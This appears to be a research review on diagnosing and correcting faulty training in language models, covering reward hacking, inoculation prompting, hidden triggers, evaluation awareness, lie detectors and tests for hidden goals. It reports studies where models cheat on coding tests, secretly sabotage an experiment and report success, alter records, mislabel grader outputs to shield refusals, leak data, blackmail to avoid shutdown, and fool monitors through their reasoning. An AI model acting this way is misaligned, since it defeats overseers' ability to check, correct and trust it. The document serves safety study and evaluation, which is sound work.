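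Reusing the model's outputs as training data probably spread the habit further. Reinforcement learning made goblins more common in the outputs, and some of those outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a habit starts in 1 of every 1,000 responses. Each model's reinforcement learning doubles that rate, and the next model learns from the outputs. After four models, the habit appears in 16 of every 1,000 responses. If the developers then remove the reward that reinforced the habit but keep the data, the fifth model will still start at about 16 per 1,000.

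OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered the training data for creature words. Filtering only for goblins and gremlins would have missed part of the habit, because the search had also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter for every animal would have thrown away good data.

### Too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI also retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. Retiring the personality removed the main trigger without changing the model. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality after launch, but it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

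OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction never to mention creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (reproduced on Willison's blog, 2026). According to the Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026), the instruction appears twice in more than 3,500 words of base instructions.

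This is suppression, and OpenAI was open about it. It published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for users who want the model to mention the creatures again. Restarting GPT-5.5's training over a harmless verbal habit would have been hard to justify. If the model had learned a dangerous goal, the same delay in finding the cause would leave developers to choose between an expensive retraining run and suppressing the fault with a prompt.

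No one appears to have published measurements of whether later models, trained with the corrected reward and data, mention goblins less often. The case is therefore good evidence about how to trace a habit to its source, but much weaker evidence that fixing the source was enough.

### Leaving the reward wrong

Finding a flaw in a reward is slow, and developers might hope that enough training in good character would outweigh the flaw. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b, the open model that He and colleagues had taught to follow cues. They first trained it to follow a constitution of five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. This training combined synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning in which a judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution. They then trained the model with reinforcement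 learning on coding tasks that rewarded cheating.

The character training didn't prevent the cheating. On one set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, gpt-oss-20b without character training went from cheating 3% of the time to 38%. The models with character training also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution during the same training didn't reduce the cheating. They still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on short written tasks unlike the coding exercises, so some of the effect of the earlier training had lasted.

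In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, up from 8%. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then and caught up by 120 steps. When the constitution reward replaced the helpfulness reward on some of the other prompts, they still reached 65%.

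Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models also wrote that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure for gpt-oss-20b after the same training was 34%. In the coding experiment, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating. Good training on top of a wrong reward may therefore leave the fault in place and make it harder to detect.

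### Keeping the bad data and changing the prompt

Sometimes developers know what is wrong with the training data but can't filter it out. A company might know that a model can cheat on some of its thousands of coding exercises, but not which ones. Developers using inoculation prompting keep all the exercises and train the model with a prompt that permits or requests the bad behavior. They remove that prompt before release. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so this training should do less to make it dishonest in general.

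Prompting for a bad behavior during training could weaken how strongly training reinforces it. Suppose a training example contains the behavior, and the model gives it a probability p. With the usual loss, −log p, training raises the behavior's score in proportion to 1 − p. Without a special prompt, p might be 1%, so 1 − p is 0.99. If the prompt asks for the behavior, p might be 90%, and 1 − p falls to 0.10. Adding a flattery vector during fine-tuning relies on the same idea.

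The remaining push still has an effect. Because it always occurs while the prompt is present, the model could learn to produce the bad behavior whenever it sees a similar prompt.

### Harmless prompts that bring the fault back

Dubiński and colleagues found this problem in several experiments. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example. Without an instruction, the resulting models seemed aligned on the standard questions. The researchers then asked the same questions under other instructions, some of them harmless, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The misaligned answers returned, at rates as high as 31% depending on the instruction. The harmless instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

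The triggers were even stranger in an experiment with a hidden persona. The training data mixed 90 questions whose answers fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. Earlier work had shown that models trained on this data take on the persona when a question asks for that format. Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

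Models trained without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for their names in the unusual format. Inoculation worked in nine of ten training runs, and most of those nine models never or almost never gave that answer without an instruction. They gave it nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was restored, so under that prompt the persona was stronger than in models trained without inoculation. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, in up to 90% of answers from some models and none from others. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", could trigger it.

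The result depends on the wording of the inoculation prompt. A different prompt, about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The result also depends on the model. In another experiment, users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned preparing class materials, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

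Developers can therefore understand the fault well enough to write an inoculation prompt and still not know which later prompts will trigger it. They can test the inoculation prompt and close variants, but few people would think to test its opposite.

### Training on the model's own answers and reasoning

In these experiments, the models learned from text they hadn't written. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own outputs. If an inoculation prompt already leads the model to produce the bad behavior, the model should already assign those outputs a fairly high probability, so there should be less to learn from them.

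Dubiński and colleagues tested this with 6,000 trivia questions and confident wrong answers, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. They also tested whether including written reasoning helps, which can give an innocent explanation for a wrong answer, such as that the user asked for one. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions when the exact inoculation prompt was present.

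| Model | Answers it trained on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model's | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, written after reasoning that the researchers then deleted | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers roughly halved the rate, and harmless or opposite prompts no longer triggered any misalignment. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably in another test, but not Qwen3-32B. Across several datasets, those two models showed more conditional misalignment when they were less likely to produce the training answers themselves, which fits the calculation above.

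The benefit of reasoning is harder to interpret. Most of the improvement, 12.1 of 15.3 percentage points, came from answers whose reasoning the researchers had deleted. Those answers still contained the empty markers where the reasoning had been, and the other model might have written them differently because it reasoned first. Only the remaining 3.2 points clearly come from the reasoning text.

These details could explain why inoculation prompting has worked better in practice. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues used it to reduce emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a realistic reinforcement learning setup at Anthropic, which has since begun using the technique to train Claude. That training was on-policy and included reasoning throughout. The fault was reward hacking, which may be less connected to general malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona. But the tests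 didn't include the inoculation prompt, so the 75–90% doesn't measure how the models behave when they see a similar prompt.

### Documents instead of a prompt

An inoculation prompt works only if developers control the training that contains the fault. Protecting a model in advance would be more useful, because later training could then go wrong without making the model broadly misaligned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried this with synthetic documents that carried the same message as an inoculation prompt.

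They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. One was an invented magazine article about how AI safety researchers had learned to welcome the search for loopholes. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

The model then went through reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to pass, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The prompt contained hints about these tricks. In some runs it also contained an inoculation prompt, one version of which read "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Control runs used a version of the problems with the loopholes closed. Each condition without the documents had five runs, and each condition with them had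 four.

Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures to give each model a misalignment score. Eight came from conversations run by an automated auditor. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague to expand its own role.

Models trained with the inoculation prompt still cheated, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 after learning to cheat, which was worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 scored by models that had neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so if the documents made no difference, the chance that every run with them would score worse than every unprotected run is 1/126, or about 0.008.

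Part of the problem was present before any reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the rate of misbehavior in the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny don't know why, and they note that critics consider this kind of scenario unrealistic. Leaving it out gives a fairer view of what the reinforcement learning did:

| Model | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after learning to cheat | Increase |
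|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without the documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama with the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase was about four times as large with the documents. Most of that increase came from learning to cheat, since the score of the model with the documents rose only to 0.334 when it trained on the problems without loopholes. The documents also made the model start cheating sooner, but the extra practice doesn't explain the difference, because both kinds of model ended up cheating nearly all the time and misalignment stopped rising once they did.

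### Endorsing an idea without generalizing from it

Before the reinforcement learning, the documents had seemed to work. Jose and Stastny had asked the model about reward hacking directly, tested whether its approval carried over to related tasks, argued against that approval over several turns, and asked the model to judge its own cheating. The model was more favorable to reward hacking than the original Llama on all of these tests, so a developer who relied on them would have expected it to be protected.

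Jose and Stastny suggest that the model had already learned a link between reward hacking and bad character from its pretraining data. The documents changed what it said about reward hacking but did not break that link, and may have strengthened it. To check whether documents can affect later learning at all, they wrote another 19,000 that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. Llama had not previously linked the two. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone.

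This fits Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, in which documents also created a new association. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that the distinction between new and existing associations isn't clear-cut, because the failed documents were also meant to create a new association, between reward hacking and helpfulness. The two sets of documents also differed in subject.

Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny's own comparison covers one model and one set of coding problems, and its 200 million tokens of documents are few compared with the pretraining they had to override. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also includes the idea behind inoculation prompting, and training on it at a larger scale may work better. For now, developers who can't correct a reward have better evidence for adding a prompt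 during the faulty training than for training on documents beforehand.

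## Checking whether the goal is gone or only hidden

After a correction, developers need evidence that the model has lost the wrong goal and hasn't merely stopped showing it on the usual tests. They can look for that evidence with six checks.

| Check | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fresh distinguishing cases | The correction works beyond the examples used in training | Other kinds of case |
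| 2. Cues from the faulty training data | Those cues don't bring the behavior back | Cues nobody thought to try |
| 3. Audits by people who didn't design the fix | A search with different assumptions found nothing | Situations the auditors didn't think of, and models that act differently in tests |
| 4. Internal measurements | The known representation of the proxy no longer drives behavior | Representations nobody has found |
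| 5. Further training on related and unrelated data | That much training doesn't bring the behavior back | Longer or different training |
| 6. Capability tests | The model kept the skills tested | Untested skills, and whether the fault is gone |

Further training changes the weights, so developers should run that check on copies of the model.

### How many clean answers are enough

Developers should set test cases aside before the correction starts, preferably including every case of one kind. The cheating model that He and colleagues built followed four kinds of cue, so a strict test would be to correct it on three kinds and then check whether it still follows the fourth.

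If a model fails with probability p on each sample, and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves possible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all 800 answers from the usual eight-question test for emergent misalignment are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.37%. The table shows how often a faulty model would pass by luck, starting with the 0.41% failure rate that remained under the coding prompt after harmless retraining.

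| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 800 samples | Chance of no failures in 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41% | 4% | less than 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.041% | 72% | 29% |

Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 samples with no failures. If one sample fails, it takes about 4,700 samples in total, with no second failure. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

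These figures assume independent samples, but 100 answers to one question aren't independent tests of how a model treats other questions. Suppose the eight questions were a random draw from everything users ask, and none exposed the fault. With n = 8, the formula shows that up to 31% of users' questions could still expose it. For the 48 questions that He and colleagues kept out of training, the same calculation gives 6%. With a budget of 800 samples, developers learn more about the overall failure rate from 800 different questions than from 100 answers to each of eight.

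### When the trigger is missing from the test

More samples don't help if none of the prompts contains the trigger. If a share q of the prompts contains it and the model fails on a share r of those, the overall failure rate is qr, which is zero when q is zero, however large r is.

Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on recipes, some with poisoned fish. It gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. If the fault depends entirely on mentions of the sea, no number of answers to the original question would reveal it. About 70 answers to the maritime version would have a 95% chance of including at least one misaligned answer.

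Developers who have correctly diagnosed the fault need fewer tests because they know which prompts to try. Suppose one in 1,000 user prompts mentions the sea. Developers who suspect the sea can test only those prompts and would need 70 answers, while developers who sample prompts at random would need about 70,000 to find this fault with the same confidence.

If developers misdiagnose a failure, their tests can miss the same cases as their fix. Suppose the mouse ignores cheese that is far from the fork in the path, but in every recorded failure the cheese also happened to be in the bottom half of the maze. Developers who blame the bottom half will train the mouse on mazes with cheese there, then test it on new mazes of the same kind. The mouse could pass every test and still ignore distant cheese in the top left. Developers should therefore choose some test cases at random and others to check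 explanations they rejected.

For the second check, they can write prompts using cues from the faulty data, including its subjects, answer formats and instructions. They should run the same prompts on the original model, since some prompts would make any model misbehave. They should also look at each question separately. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a larger share of insecure code showed less misalignment on some questions, which the average over all questions hid.

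### How training on a test spoils it

Passing a test is good evidence that a model has been corrected only if a model with a hidden fault would probably fail. Suppose a properly corrected model passes 95% of the time and a model with a hidden fault passes 20% of the time. A pass then favors real correction by 0.95/0.20, or almost 5 to 1. If the developers train on examples like those in the test, the model with the hidden fault might pass 90% of the time. A pass would then favor real correction by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

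This happened to the blackmail test when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on similar scenarios.

Developers can also spoil a test by using it to choose between fixes, even if none of it is in the training data. If each ineffective fix has a 5% chance of passing, developers who try 20 of them and keep whichever passes have a 64% chance of accepting one. They need a final test that plays no part in choosing the fix, and a new one if they change the fix after seeing the result.

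Descriptions of tests can also reach a model through its training data. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that models that know how evaluations work may score as safer even if they never mention being tested (cited in Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*).

The same problem affects graders, because a model can learn to give answers that one grader scores highly. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this by training models on one grader's scores and testing them with another. The choice of grader can also change the result considerably. GPT-4o-mini flagged 3.8% of answers as misaligned in the model that He and colleagues corrected with supervised fine-tuning, while two other graders flagged 8.3% and 12.1%. But the grader that flagged 12.1% also flagged 13.0% of the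 original, healthy model's answers, so developers need to compare the corrected model's score with the original's from the same grader.

### Audits by people who didn't design the fix

People who design a fix tend to test for the failures they had in mind, so outsiders should run the third check. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal the misalignment behind the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved using only the permitted systems. It has since added such exercises and given METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

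Auditors can also miss a failure in evidence they already have. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Auditors should grade actions both with and without the model's reasoning.

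### New failures in the summer of 2026

A model can pass an old test and fail badly in a new situation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers. They wrote simulated workplace scenarios, used the auditing tool Petri to run them with each model, and revised the scenarios until they found serious misbehavior.

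| Situation | What the model did wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| An AI lab plans an experiment that the model objects to | Secretly sabotaged it | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 11 of 20 runs; Kimi K2.6: 1; ten other models: 0 |
| A startup founder hides a payment from investors | Altered company records | DeepSeek V4: 20 of 20 runs; GPT-5.5: 13; Claude Opus 4.8: 1 |
| The model grades transcripts that will be used in training | Gave a label it knew was wrong | Claude Mythos Preview: 86% of calls; Claude Opus 4.8: 74%; GPT-5.5: 11% |
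| An AI lab publishes a misleading safety result | Leaked confidential information | Claude Opus 4.7: 3 of 20 runs; six other models: 1 each; six more: 0 |

In the first scenario, Gemini objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations related to introspection. In one run, it set the data specifying what to remove to zeros, so the experiment did nothing, and then reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions.

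The last row counts only leaks by the model itself. In an earlier run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors but couldn't. It then gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a post that would raise the issue with other labs. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated way to count this kind of coaching.

The grading failure matters most for acceptance tests, since developers often use one model to grade another. Each transcript showed a Claude model refusing an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Opus 4.8 mislabeled 74% of calls when told that this label would be used to train the refusal away, but only 3.3% when told that the "compliant" label would be penalized instead. The transcripts were the same, so the expected consequence must have influenced the labels.

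Mythos Preview still mislabeled 28% of calls with the consequence left out. A stricter definition of compliance reduced its mislabeling rate from 86% to 6.7% even with the original warning, mostly because the model declined to give a label. Developers should define the labels precisely, let the grader abstain, and check its results with a model from another company. Models from other companies did much better here, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

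Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the older blackmail tests, but these results show that passing those tests is weak evidence about how a model will behave in other situations. They don't show that the earlier correction only hid the blackmail fault, because models in the older tests blackmailed people to avoid being shut down, whereas the Claude graders were protecting refusals they considered right. Kutasov and colleagues improved the blackmail scores partly by training Claude to reason about ethics. That training might also have made Claude more willing to act on its own ethical judgment, but Lynch and colleagues didn't test this.

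Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these failure rates, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. Zero failures in 20 runs is also weak evidence of safety, since it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

### Models that recognize a test

An audit can also mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who only searched the models' reasoning for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

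Recognizing a test can make a model look safer than it is. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Recognizing a test may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's simulated break-in scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where it wrote that the systems or the people were fake. This was true, so the test may have overstated the danger. But Mythos 5 had made a similar claim about the real internet during the original incident, so developers can't simply discount those runs.

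Other evidence suggests the effect is small. Knecht and colleagues (2026), cited by Donnelly and colleagues, added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open models, and the models' answers changed little, if at all. But a model could recognize a test without writing such a remark. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to judge a leading model's alignment because its output so often included remarks that it was being tested.

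Collecting more samples doesn't solve this. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of behavioral tests can't identify what a model is pursuing if the model acts differently when it detects signs of testing. The argument also applies to a model that isn't scheming but has overfitted to the style of test prompts, since it would produce the same results.

More realistic prompts can help. In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, developers take recent conversations with users and replace the old model's response with one written by the new model. This removes most of the signs of a test and gives a representative sample of prompts. After release, the developers can compare the predicted failure rates with the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that collecting enough samples and noticing the failures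 in them remain problems. Replayed conversations also contain only the triggers that users have already supplied.

### Looking inside the corrected model

If developers know where the model represented the proxy, they can check whether changing that representation still changes the model's behavior. They can also look for signs that the model is hiding something, but current detectors are poor at this.

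Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to test such detectors. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they think they are being tested. They then trained the model to keep using the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The sign therefore marked answers where the model had apparently recognized a test without saying so.

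When a prompt told the model that it was one of the fictional models, it added the sign to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It was evidently recognizing exam-like questions, which should have been easy to detect. Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes, 22 measurements based on which words the activations favored, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None reliably predicted the sign. They had built these detectors on the original Qwen model, so a detector built on the corrected model might do better.

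Lie detectors can look much better in development than in use. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes detectors that scored a deceptive answer higher than a truthful one 94% of the time in an 8-billion-parameter model and 98% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter one. But most of that success came from lies the researchers had instructed the models to tell. Of the lies told without instructions, the detectors flagged 9% in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one. These lies were subtle, which may explain part of the gap. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that detectors can do much worse on lying that a model learned in training than on lying in response to a prompt, and a hidden proxy is more like lying learned in training.

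Training against a detector weakens it further. If training penalizes a model whenever the detector flags it, the model can stop lying, or it can represent its lies in a way the detector doesn't pick up. Both lower the detector's score, so developers should keep at least one detector out of training or build a new one on the corrected model's activations. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* did the latter and found that its estimates of undetected deception didn't depend on using the old detector.

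Researchers need known examples of hidden goals to test even a new detector. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why these examples are hard to produce. If researchers train a model to hold a false belief and then to hide it completely, they can no longer use the model's behavior to confirm that it holds the belief. One way to avoid this is to choose beliefs that affect what the model does as well as what it says.

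### Further training and the skills that remain

For the fifth check, developers train one copy on examples of the old fault and another on ordinary material such as reasoning problems. A pass means more if they choose the amount of data and the learning rate in advance. He et al. tried three learning rates, and the correction methods mostly kept the same ranking, except at the highest rate in the cheating experiment, where every method deteriorated badly.

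For the copy trained on faulty examples, the control is again a model that never had the fault. The copy trained on ordinary material needs the uncorrected faulty model as its control, because ordinary training can repair a fault by itself. GRPO had failed to correct the smaller cheating model, Qwen3-4B, which still followed cues 74.8% of the time. After training on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples, that rate fell to 5.2%. A developer who measured only the final rate would have wrongly credited GRPO with the improvement.

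Capability tests, including one for the skill the fault relied on, need enough questions to detect a loss. For example, He and colleagues used 200 multiple-choice questions. At about 55% accuracy, a single run has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so it could miss a real loss of several points. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,400 questions. Asking the model the same questions before and after the correction would reduce the number needed.

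A good capability score isn't evidence that the fault is gone. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, because none of the test's questions had a marine setting.
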